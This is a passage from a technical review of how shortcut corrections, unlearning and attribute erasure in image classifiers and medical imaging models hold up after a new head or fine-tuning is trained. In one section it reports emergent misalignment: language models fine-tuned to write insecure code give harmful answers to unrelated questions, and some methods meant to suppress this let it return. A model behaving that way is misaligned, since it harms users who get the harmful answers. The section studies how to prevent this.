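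Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, confirm that such recovery does not require leftover information. On CIFAR-100, a linear probe recognised 75.5% of images from classes the network had never seen, compared with 4.6% when the probe was applied to a network with random weights. Recovery was higher for more accurate networks because good general features separate even unfamiliar classes.

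Retraining the head can bring a forgotten class back even without real images. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) generate random vectors in the representation space and classify them with the existing head. They keep the labels of the most confidently classified vectors, relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class, and retrain the head on both. Several unlearning methods were substantially reversible this way, but only some were more reversible than retraining the network without the class.

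For the band-aid classifier, the same control would be a network trained on balanced images from the start. If a new biased head lowers this network's worst-group accuracy as much as it lowers the corrected network's, the drop is little evidence of what the correction left behind. Someone about to train that head faces the same risk whether or not the drop comes from an incomplete correction, but the cause matters for deciding whether a more thorough correction would have helped.

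### Moving to another task

Transferring a network to another task usually involves training a new head, and the artifact can affect that head's predictions even if the new data contain no bias. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then trained a new last layer for each of several other image datasets, none of which contained the square. Adding the square to test images caused more errors than it did with a backbone trained on clean photographs. Showing the square equally often in every class of the new training data did not fully prevent these extra errors.

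The same happened with features that nobody had planted. A yellow circle makes ImageNet classifiers more likely to predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls, but yellow circles still skewed the predictions of ImageNet networks adapted to it. The circles did not skew the predictions of a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

A correction for one task may therefore not help with the next. Deng and colleagues froze their hair-colour backbones and trained new heads to recognise smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 74.0% with the group DRO backbone and 74.2% with the standard one. Adding the regulariser raised the group DRO figure to 79.6%. However, it lowered worst-group accuracy for three other methods that reweight the training examples, in one case from 71.3% to 68.0%. The regulariser had also made an open mouth harder to decode from some backbones, reducing probe accuracy by up to 13.2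 points, and a smile is hard to recognise without that information.

### Training every layer

Whether full fine-tuning restores a shortcut or removes it depends largely on the new data. Salman and colleagues give a linear example. For an input $\mathbf x$ with label $y\in\{0,1\}$, the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf w}\,\ell=\bigl(\sigma(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x)-y\bigr)\,\mathbf x,$$

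where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Every update is a multiple of a training input, so the weights cannot change in a direction at right angles to all the inputs. If the new images contain no band-aids, and the band-aid feature is 0 in their absence, its weight stays exactly as it was. An uncorrected classifier keeps its shortcut, and by the same argument a corrected one stays corrected.

The same guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because training on one kind of input changes features that other inputs also use. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to recover unlearned content when fine-tuned on harmless data that do not include it. *UNO* (2025) tests image-generating models. After a short relearning attack, its unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained control on handwritten digits, but more on faces. Neither outcome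 could be predicted from the models' behaviour immediately after unlearning.

Full fine-tuning on suitable data can also correct a dependence on the artifact that a new head cannot. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, training every layer on data without the yellow square reduced the network's dependence on it, and training every layer on data with the square spread evenly across classes removed it. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that a modest change in the fine-tuning data can be enough to reduce bias. In one CelebA experiment, changing the strength of the spurious correlation in those data from 20% to 30% cut the bias of a network with a biased pretrained backbone almost in half, without lowering its performance.

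New data can also cancel an earlier correction. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) compared language models given different interventions before fine-tuning. On a set of Wikipedia comments, the bias of the fine-tuned models was mostly the same regardless of the earlier intervention.

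## Encoded patient attributes in medical imaging models

Networks trained only to detect disease also encode patients' race, sex and age, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. The tests that worked for band-aids do not directly apply here, because nobody can paste an attribute such as age into an X-ray or crop it out.

### Race in a chest X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists cannot. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other institutions. Obvious proxies did not explain these results, since body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses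 with at most 0.61.

The researchers then trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect disease, froze its backbone and fitted a new last layer to predict race, which achieved an AUROC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. Radiologists would not notice such use because they can't see race in the image.

Race is harder to decode from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly to other institutions. It attributes the race predictions to known confounders, just as a probe for band-aids can succeed by detecting the diagnosis.

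### Encoding without evidence of use

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) challenged the inference that a model that encodes a patient attribute also uses it. They fitted the same kind of race probe to four DenseNet-121 backbones, using CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

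| Backbone trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet backbone was not trained on X-rays, yet a probe could decode race from it as accurately as from the disease model. The probe's success on the disease model therefore does not show that the model learned anything about race from its training on disease.

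The disease head might be like the corrected head in the two-feature model and give no weight to the features that the race probe relies on. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. The comparison is fair here because a DenseNet-121, like a ResNet-50, ends in a single linear layer.

To look for signs that the disease-only network used patient attributes, they trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network, so adding race and sex labels did not improve this prediction. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which representations vary most. In the disease-only network, the first component separated sick patients from healthy ones and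 showed no visible pattern for race or sex, although younger patients clustered towards "no finding".

This is weak evidence that the network ignored race, because a head can use a direction along which the representations hardly vary. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection could miss weak associations, and they did find in statistical tests that the effusion scores of Black patients were distributed differently.

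Unequal error rates across racial groups do not prove that a network uses encoded race. On CheXpert, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for Black patients at a rate about 3 percentage points above the 20% target. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, this difference disappeared, but the network still performed worse on Black patients for effusion.

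### Why age is not like a ruler

A ruler has no bearing on whether a lesion is malignant, so a network should not use it at all. Age does bear on many diagnoses. For a patient of age $a$ with image $x$, the log odds of disease are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid x,a)}{P(y=0\mid x,a)}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid y=1,a)}{P(x\mid y=0,a)}+\ln\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of patients of that age who have the disease. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have it, the last term differs by 1.56 between them. An accurate network should then give an older patient a higher score even when the image evidence is equally strong. The first term can depend on age as well, because healthy organs change as people grow older.

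The last term here contributes to the log odds in the same way as the band-aid's $(\ln 9)\,s$ in the two-feature model. An artifact and a relevant attribute can have the same mathematical form, but they differ in whether the association will hold where doctors use the network. Band-aids accompany benign lesions because of how the photographs were collected, whereas glaucoma becomes more common with age.

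A real association can be stronger or weaker in the training data than in reality. Sharma (2026) points out in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that the healthy people in PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, are younger than the glaucoma patients because of how the dataset was put together. A network trained on PAPILA may give age too much weight.

Race is a harder case to classify. Gichoya's team define it as a social construct, and it may be linked to disease only indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status. The strength of that link can vary by place and over time.

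Artifacts and patient attributes also require different tests. Researchers can insert a timestamp without changing the rest of the image, as in the ClArC experiments, but making a patient look twenty years older means changing the organs that the diagnosis depends on. For patient attributes, they therefore vary how they train the network or which patients they compare.

### The shortcut test

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether its fairness changes too. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. For age, the test has five steps:

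1. Put two heads on one backbone, one for the disease and one for age, and update the backbone's weights $\theta$ by
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}}+\kappa\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}}\bigr),$$
where $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $\kappa$ makes the backbone encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it encode age less.
2. Train networks with 25 values of $\kappa$ and five random seeds for each, 125 in all.
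3. Freeze each backbone, fit a linear probe for age and record its average error in years.
4. Fit two logistic regressions of the network's decision on age, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. The average size of the two slopes, called the separation, measures unfairness. A separation of 0.02 means that the odds of a positive decision change by about 22% per decade of age.
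5. Discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8, then compute the rank correlation between the probe's error and the separation. A negative correlation means that networks that encode age less are fairer, which suggests a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also removed some training images to strengthen the correlation between age and effusion in one version of the data and to balance it in another. They tested acne detection in a separate dataset of skin conditions.

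| Task | Difference in mean age (years) | Rank correlation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The clearest evidence that encoding an attribute differs from using it comes from networks that encoded age equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their average separation was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) when trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) when trained on biased data.

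The test also found a race-based shortcut in detecting enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) on CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

The acne result is less clear. The networks encoded age and were much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. They suggest other causes, such as too few examples of how acne looks in older people. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the conclusions differ mainly because only the effusion result has a P-value below 0.05.

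The shortcut test evaluates a training method, not a particular trained network, and it does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect. Reversing the age gradient may also damage features needed for the diagnosis. On the original effusion data, the networks that encoded age least were slightly fairer but less accurate.

### When encoding tracks unfairness

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a much closer relation between encoding and unfairness. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, another public set of chest X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more dangerous error, either missing a disease or wrongly reporting "no finding". The table shows how this gap correlated with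 the AUROC of a linear probe for the attribute.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

These results are compatible with those of Brown's team. Each correlation compares networks trained on the same data for the same task, and in that setting Brown's team also found, using the shortcut test, that encoding and unfairness can be correlated. The relation did not hold between datasets in which age predicted the disease to different degrees. The correlations also don't show that encoding causes unfairness, because some of the training methods aim to remove the attribute from the representation or to equalise performance between groups, and so may affect both encoding and unfairness.

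Stronger encoding of an attribute does not reliably indicate a larger gap in error rates, whether the comparison is between attributes or between datasets. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small heads on frozen encoders to diagnose CheXpert images. With RAD-DINO, a linear probe identified sex perfectly and age group with an AUROC of 0.90. Yet the networks wrongly classified men and women as healthy at nearly equal rates, but made this error 13.6 percentage points more often for patients under 40 than for the largest age group.

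Erasing sex, race and age with LEACE and retraining the heads reduced the gap for patients under 40 to 10.1 points. With another encoder, BiomedCLIP, the gap fell from 16.7 points to 5.4. Because these results come from an intervention, they are better evidence that the models used the attributes than the probe's score is. They apply only to linearly encoded information, since after erasure a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994.

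### Age as a shortcut or as a sign of disease

Erasing age often makes diagnosis less accurate, for one of two reasons. The classifier may have relied on age because older patients in the dataset are more often ill. Or the disease may change the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease.

To distinguish between these explanations, Sharma pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If erasing the age and sex directions still lowers a refitted classifier's AUROC more than erasing directions fitted to shuffled attributes does, the disease and the attributes probably share features.

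On PAPILA, erasure lowered the AUROC for glaucoma by up to 0.090, but the loss disappeared when Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. After matching, no loss exceeded the test's resolution of 0.005 across twelve combinations of encoder and diagnosis. For cardiomegaly, matching by age alone left a small loss, which disappeared after matching by sex as well.

Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the original losses. But the test could easily miss a biological overlap. In one check, Sharma moved the features of glaucoma patients half a standard deviation along the age direction. Erasure then caused a loss of 0.125 on all patients, but the excess loss after matching was only 0.007, because the refitted classifier recovered much of the erased signal from correlated features.

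The amount of age information in an encoder did not predict how much a classifier relied on that information. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variance in age from the features of RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images, but only 34% from those of DINOv2. Erasing the age information nevertheless reduced the classifier's performance more with DINOv2 (by 0.090) than with RETFound (by 0.057).

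### The cost of removing an attribute

If an attribute is related to the disease, removing it completely can create new errors. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. Suppose the representation has the same distribution in two groups. The network must then diagnose the disease in the same share $q$ of each group. If the true share in group $a$ is $\pi_a$, the group's error rate $e_a$ is at least $|q-\pi_a|$, and therefore

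$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1| .$$

If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, equalising the groups' feature distributions across all patients forces their two error rates to add up to at least 20%, however clear the images are. Equalising the distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this bound and gives both groups the same error rates.

Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on CheXpert, after removing half of the women with the disease to make its prevalence more unequal between men and women. The table gives the results for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far the average predicted risk is from the true rate.

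| Representation | Best probe (AUROC) | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Similar distribution overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Similar distribution within each diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both approaches made the error rates more equal but made the risk estimates less accurate for at least one group. The predicted harm to error rates appeared in some tabular datasets, and in one of them the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. It did not appear in the X-rays, possibly because the removal was incomplete. Weakening an unnecessarily strong encoding of sex helped in these experiments, but this doesn't show that an ideal network would encode nothing about sex.

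### What encoding predicts at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on five other chest X-ray datasets. Networks with a small fairness gap on the original data did not reliably have a small gap on the new data. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for five of the sixteen pairs of task and attribute.

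Among networks with acceptable accuracy, choosing the one from which the attribute was hardest to decode led to smaller gaps on new data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. This comparison averaged results over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Of the six training methods, the best on new data was a form of adversarial removal, which Kumar and colleagues had found unreliable on text.

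The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. Yang and colleagues report a P-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the comparison, but a rank-sum test on 42 results per method could not produce a value that small. The test probably compared bootstrap resamples, and a researcher can make such a P-value smaller just by drawing more resamples.

If the finding holds, it needs an explanation, because information that a frozen network does not use cannot affect its output at any hospital. The biased-head test is different because it trains a new head. The network may still have used the patient attribute in a way that did not show up in the original fairness gap. Suppose the evidence of disease in ill patients follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in younger patients but 0.5 in older ones. A network that adds 0.5 for older patients and reports disease above zero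 misses 16% of cases in both groups, so the gap is zero. At a hospital where the disease is equally visible at all ages, with a mean of 1, the same network misses 16% of cases in younger patients and 7% in older ones.

A test that changed only the network's age signal would detect the added 0.5 at either hospital. Yang and colleagues compared encoding with fairness gaps and performance measures, but not with such a test, so they have not shown that encoding predicts anything a direct test of use would miss. Encoding might do so if a network responds to age only on images unlike those at the original hospital. A test on the original images would then detect no use of age, while a probe could still show that the age information was available.

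## Which quantity a correction should be judged by

A hospital that runs a corrected network unchanged faces a different risk from one that trains a new head on the network's features. This difference is largely why researchers disagree about what a correction should achieve. They may judge it by how much the network still uses the artifact, how much it still encodes the artifact, or its susceptibility, meaning how readily a specified retraining brings the shortcut back.

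### Judging by use

The case for judging a correction by use is that a classifier affects patients only through its outputs. If adding a band-aid to an image changes no output, band-aids cannot cause a wrong diagnosis. Orgad and colleagues take encoded gender seriously as a warning sign, but they still call bias in a representation "only theoretically harmful" when there is no evidence from a concrete task.

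The next premise is that decodability cannot substitute for use, because neither implies the other. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method recovered a concept's parent category from all four language models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found often had little effect on the predicted words. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a similar example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise the object.

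The last premise is that a network needs some of the encodings that a correction might delete. For example, timestamp features help it recognise a digital clock. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) measured the harm from deletion in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Two features, A and B, lay in opposite directions along one axis. Removing B's direction raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. Training only the output layer to suppress B stopped B's output from distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, but left A's error at 0.020.

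The main objection is that a measurement of use covers only the images, directions and head that the auditor tested. Suppose band-aids don't change the decision on any of 300 randomly chosen images. Since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would change it on fewer than about 1% of similar images. But band-aids might still change the decision if they were another colour or if the photographs came from another hospital's camera.

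More tests can address much of the concern about untested images. An auditor can insert the artifact into images without needing a direction for it, and can vary its size, colour and position. A probe is also fitted and scored on a sample, so untested images are no reason to prefer one. Probes do help to interpret a positive result. As Huang and Chang point out, an intervention can show that a token affects the prediction without showing whether the token carries reliable information or only an intermediate signal.

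The dependence on the head is harder to answer. A test of use describes one head, and the result lapses when someone replaces it.

### Judging by encoding

A guarantee that still holds after the head is replaced has to come from the representation. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) contains an early version of the argument that if the representation does not predict an attribute, the output computed from it does not depend on that attribute.

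For an artifact that one can insert, the argument is short. Let $x'$ be the image $x$ with a band-aid added. If the band-aid leaves no trace at the chosen layer, then $\mathbf a(x')=\mathbf a(x)$, and therefore

$$\tilde f(\mathbf a(x'))=\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))$$

for every head $\tilde f$, including heads that nobody has trained yet. The later layers must receive nothing except $\mathbf a(x)$. In a vision transformer, clearing the band-aid from the classification token in a middle layer is not enough, because the patch tokens may write it back.

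When a trace remains, its decodability limits how much harm any head can do. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, build on a bound of this kind. They consider a data producer who publishes representations and consumers who train their own classifiers on them. Let $s=1$ mark images with the artifact, and let a head $g$ output 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign". One can treat the head's output as a guess about the artifact, with balanced accuracy

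$$\text{BA}(g)=\tfrac12\bigl[P(g=1\mid s=1)+P(g=0\mid s=0)\bigr]=\tfrac12\bigl[1+P(g=1\mid s=1)-P(g=1\mid s=0)\bigr].$$

No guess can beat the best possible probe, whose balanced accuracy is $\text{BA}^*$, so

$$\bigl|P(g=1\mid s=1)-P(g=1\mid s=0)\bigr|\le 2\,\text{BA}^*-1 .$$

If the best possible probe reaches 60%, the share of images called malignant can differ by at most 20 percentage points between images with and without the artifact. When the artifact correlates with the diagnosis, one should apply the bound separately within each diagnosis to exclude real differences in disease.

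A fitted probe gives only a lower bound on $\text{BA}^*$. If one probe reaches 60% but a better one would reach 75%, the true limit is 50 points, not 20. Elazar and Goldberg found such a gap after using adversarial removal to hide the writer's race from a network that classified the sentiment of tweets. The probe used in training fell to 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a new probe of the same design reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets left out of the adversarial training.

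Using several kinds of probe narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the most successful kind depended on the dataset. A nearest-neighbour classifier beat a neural network by 4.4 points on one set of tweets after erasure, but the neural network did better on another. Kumar and colleagues, who had shown that probes can mislead, proposed scoring how much the final classifier depends on the concept, which amounts to judging a correction by use.

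Jovanović and colleagues answer the objection by restricting the encoder. Their decision tree maps every input to one of $k$ fixed representations $z_1,\dots,z_k$, so finding the best probe becomes a matter of counting:

$$\text{BA}^*=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^k\max\bigl(P(z_i\mid s=0),\,P(z_i\mid s=1)\bigr).$$

Suppose there are three representations, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% among images with the artifact and 30%, 30% and 40% among the others. Then $\text{BA}^*=\tfrac12(0.5+0.3+0.4)=0.6$. Adding a margin for sampling error gives a certificate that holds with high probability for any classifier trained on these representations. An ordinary image backbone produces a different vector for almost every image, so counting can't give a useful estimate of the shares.

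It may also be impossible to remove every trace of an artifact from a network's representations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only language model, two different prompts give different representations of the last token, except at parameter settings that random initialisation followed by gradient descent has zero probability of reaching. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts had the same representation. The paper's algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer by finding the token at each position that produces the observed state.

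The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover VGG16. It does not cover deliberately edited representations either. Two representations can also differ in ways that no practical head can exploit. Judging a correction by encoding therefore requires stating the kind of head for which the artifact must be absent. The guarantee then covers only that kind of head, such as the two-class linear heads of Ravfogel and colleagues.

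Training the backbone removes the guarantee, because the band-aid is still in the image and new weights in the early layers can encode it again.

### Judging by susceptibility

Since probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether retraining will bring a shortcut back, it makes sense to carry out the retraining and see. Let $R$ be a full description of the procedure: the data, the layers trained, the optimiser and the number of steps. Let $u$ be the average size of the artifact's effect on the output. The risk to whoever deploys the retrained network is $u(R(f_{\text{corrected}}))$. What the correction left behind is closer to

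$$u\bigl(R(f_{\text{corrected}})\bigr)-u\bigl(R(f_{\text{control}})\bigr),$$

where the control is a network that never learned the shortcut.

The answer depends on $R$ and sometimes reverses when $R$ changes. Learning from Failure is a correction that gives more weight to examples a deliberately biased network gets wrong. When Deng and colleagues added their regulariser to it, worst-group accuracy under a new biased head rose from 44.8% to 60.0%. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training of the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 46.1% with the regulariser and 46.9% without it.

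Samanta and colleagues show that a narrow test can miss what remains of a suppressed feature. After they suppressed feature B in the output layer alone, restoring a single bias term raised the AUROC of B's output from 0.504 to 0.820. When the encoder also trained during suppression, at the same learning rate as the output layer, the same repair gave an AUROC of 0.501. A linear probe did little better, at 0.511, but more flexible predictors still detected B.

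A larger output does not always mean that the feature has returned. Replacing B's suppressed score with its absolute value increased the output, but more for inputs without B than for inputs with it, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A retraining test should therefore compare outputs for images with and without the artifact.

The risk itself depends on the retraining procedure $R$, since a corrected network can be safe under one kind of retraining and unsafe under another. A sensible test uses the planned procedure, or a range of procedures if the plan is unknown. Such a test cannot show that the correction is durable under every kind of retraining.

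### Preventing new reliance during fine-tuning

If susceptibility is the concern, a correction could target the retraining and leave the representation alone. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) take this approach with language models in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They argue for removing the spurious correlation but keeping the latent factor behind it, because the pretrained model may need that factor for the task.

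Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to them, every training example carries both the task and the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learns both.

Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records the change $\Delta\mathbf W$ in each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple pieces, ordered by size:

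$$\Delta\mathbf W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf v_i^\top .$$

GRASP takes the largest piece, $\mathbf u_1\mathbf v_1^\top$, as the spurious factor. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again from the pretrained model, removing that piece from every gradient $\mathbf G$:

$$\mathbf G'=\mathbf G-(\mathbf u_1^\top\mathbf G\mathbf v_1)\,\mathbf u_1\mathbf v_1^\top .$$

Since $\mathbf u_1$ and $\mathbf v_1$ have length one, $\mathbf u_1^\top\mathbf G'\mathbf v_1=0$. Under plain gradient descent, $\mathbf u_1^\top\mathbf W\mathbf v_1$ therefore keeps its pretrained value, so fine-tuning can't strengthen the model's reliance along this piece or remove any reliance that was already there.

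Why should the largest piece be the spurious factor? Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task's effect spreads over $r$ roughly equal pieces. With enough training examples, the product of the cosines between the true persona directions and the estimated ones is then at least about

$$1-\frac{2m}{\alpha\sqrt r},$$

where $m$ is the size of the average task gradient and $\alpha$ that of the persona gradient. For $m/\alpha=0.2$ and $r=16$ this is 0.9. For $m/\alpha=2$ and $r=4$ it is −1, which guarantees nothing. With a subtle artifact, the largest piece could belong to the task itself, and GRASP would then obstruct the learning it is supposed to protect.

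The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The task was to write insecure code, so a higher score in the last column means more of the fine-tuning survived. The variant with a labelled direction projects gradients in the same way but gets the direction from examples of aligned and misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions (%) | Insecure code on request (%) |
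|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

These figures include incoherent answers. Without them, ordinary fine-tuning gave only 4.0% misaligned answers, so GRASP had much less misalignment to remove. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned between the first and second epochs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions.

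A second experiment, in which a smaller model learned to give subtly bad medical advice, supports the case for keeping the factor. Deleting the direction at inference cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7% to 0.3%, but it also lowered the model's adherence to the trained style on medical questions from 2.28 to 1.18 on a five-point scale. GRASP cut misaligned answers to 0.5% and left adherence at 2.28. In a third experiment, on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts, GRASP reduced the drift towards right-leaning answers on other topics by more than half but did not eliminate it.

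*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) places the shortcut at the opposite end of the same decomposition. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, keeping only the largest pieces of $\Delta\mathbf W$ shrank the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The results may be compatible, since a persona shared by every training example could dominate the update in a way that an ordinary classification shortcut does not. But a piece's rank alone is not enough to tell whether it carries the shortcut.

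GRASP's constraint also lasts only as long as its own training run. A later fine-tuning without it could build the reliance that GRASP prevented.

### Matching the test to the situation

Which test should decide depends on what will happen to the network after the correction.

| Situation | Decisive test | Supporting evidence | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model in service | Insert the artifact into images of every class and measure the change in output | Group accuracies, directional sensitivity | Source of the images, variants of the artifact, changes in logits and decisions for each class |
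| Replaced head | Train the planned head on the planned or biased data, then measure use | Probes on the frozen features | Data, type of head, optimiser, number of steps and runs, result for a control network |
| Full fine-tuning | Carry out the planned fine-tuning, then measure use | Biased-head test, probes before and after | Layers trained, learning rate, results at several checkpoints |
| Shared backbone | A certified bound for every head, where the encoder permits one | Several kinds of probe, new heads for several tasks | Layer, probes, baselines, other information lost |

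For a frozen model, a high probe score should not overturn a good result from a thorough insertion test. The score may help identify further images to test, but the artifact's presence in the representation is not itself a fault. For attributes that can't be inserted, such as age, researchers should report that they inferred use indirectly.

Once the head is replaced, the old head's behaviour no longer matters, which is why group DRO's worst-group accuracy could fall under a new biased head. A new head can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the artifact, so the auditor should insert the artifact again after retraining rather than rely on worst-group accuracy alone.

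Two further unlearning studies on CIFAR-10 confirm that probe scores need a control here too. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), linear probes still recognised 70% to 83% of the images of a supposedly forgotten class. In separate experiments, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) found that a probe scored 83.3% even on the network retrained as a reference for successful forgetting.

A probe is weaker evidence before full fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning will change the layers it examined. The length of the test also matters, since an auditor who stopped after one epoch would have approved the labelled version of gradient projection, whose misalignment rate was almost ten times higher an epoch later. If the planned run is impractical to repeat, a shorter one is still useful, provided the auditor reports its length and does not extrapolate.

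A correction should be judged by residual encoding only when it is made to a shared backbone, because the backbone's developer cannot test heads that other people have yet to train. But no available test can settle whether an ordinary neural backbone still encodes the artifact, so the developer can only report which probes and heads failed to recover or use it.

Removing more of an attribute can also make the backbone less useful to other users. When Deng and colleagues added their regulariser to group DRO, gender became harder to decode from the CelebA backbone, but so did lipstick and heavy makeup, which the correction was not meant to remove. Probe accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy makeup.
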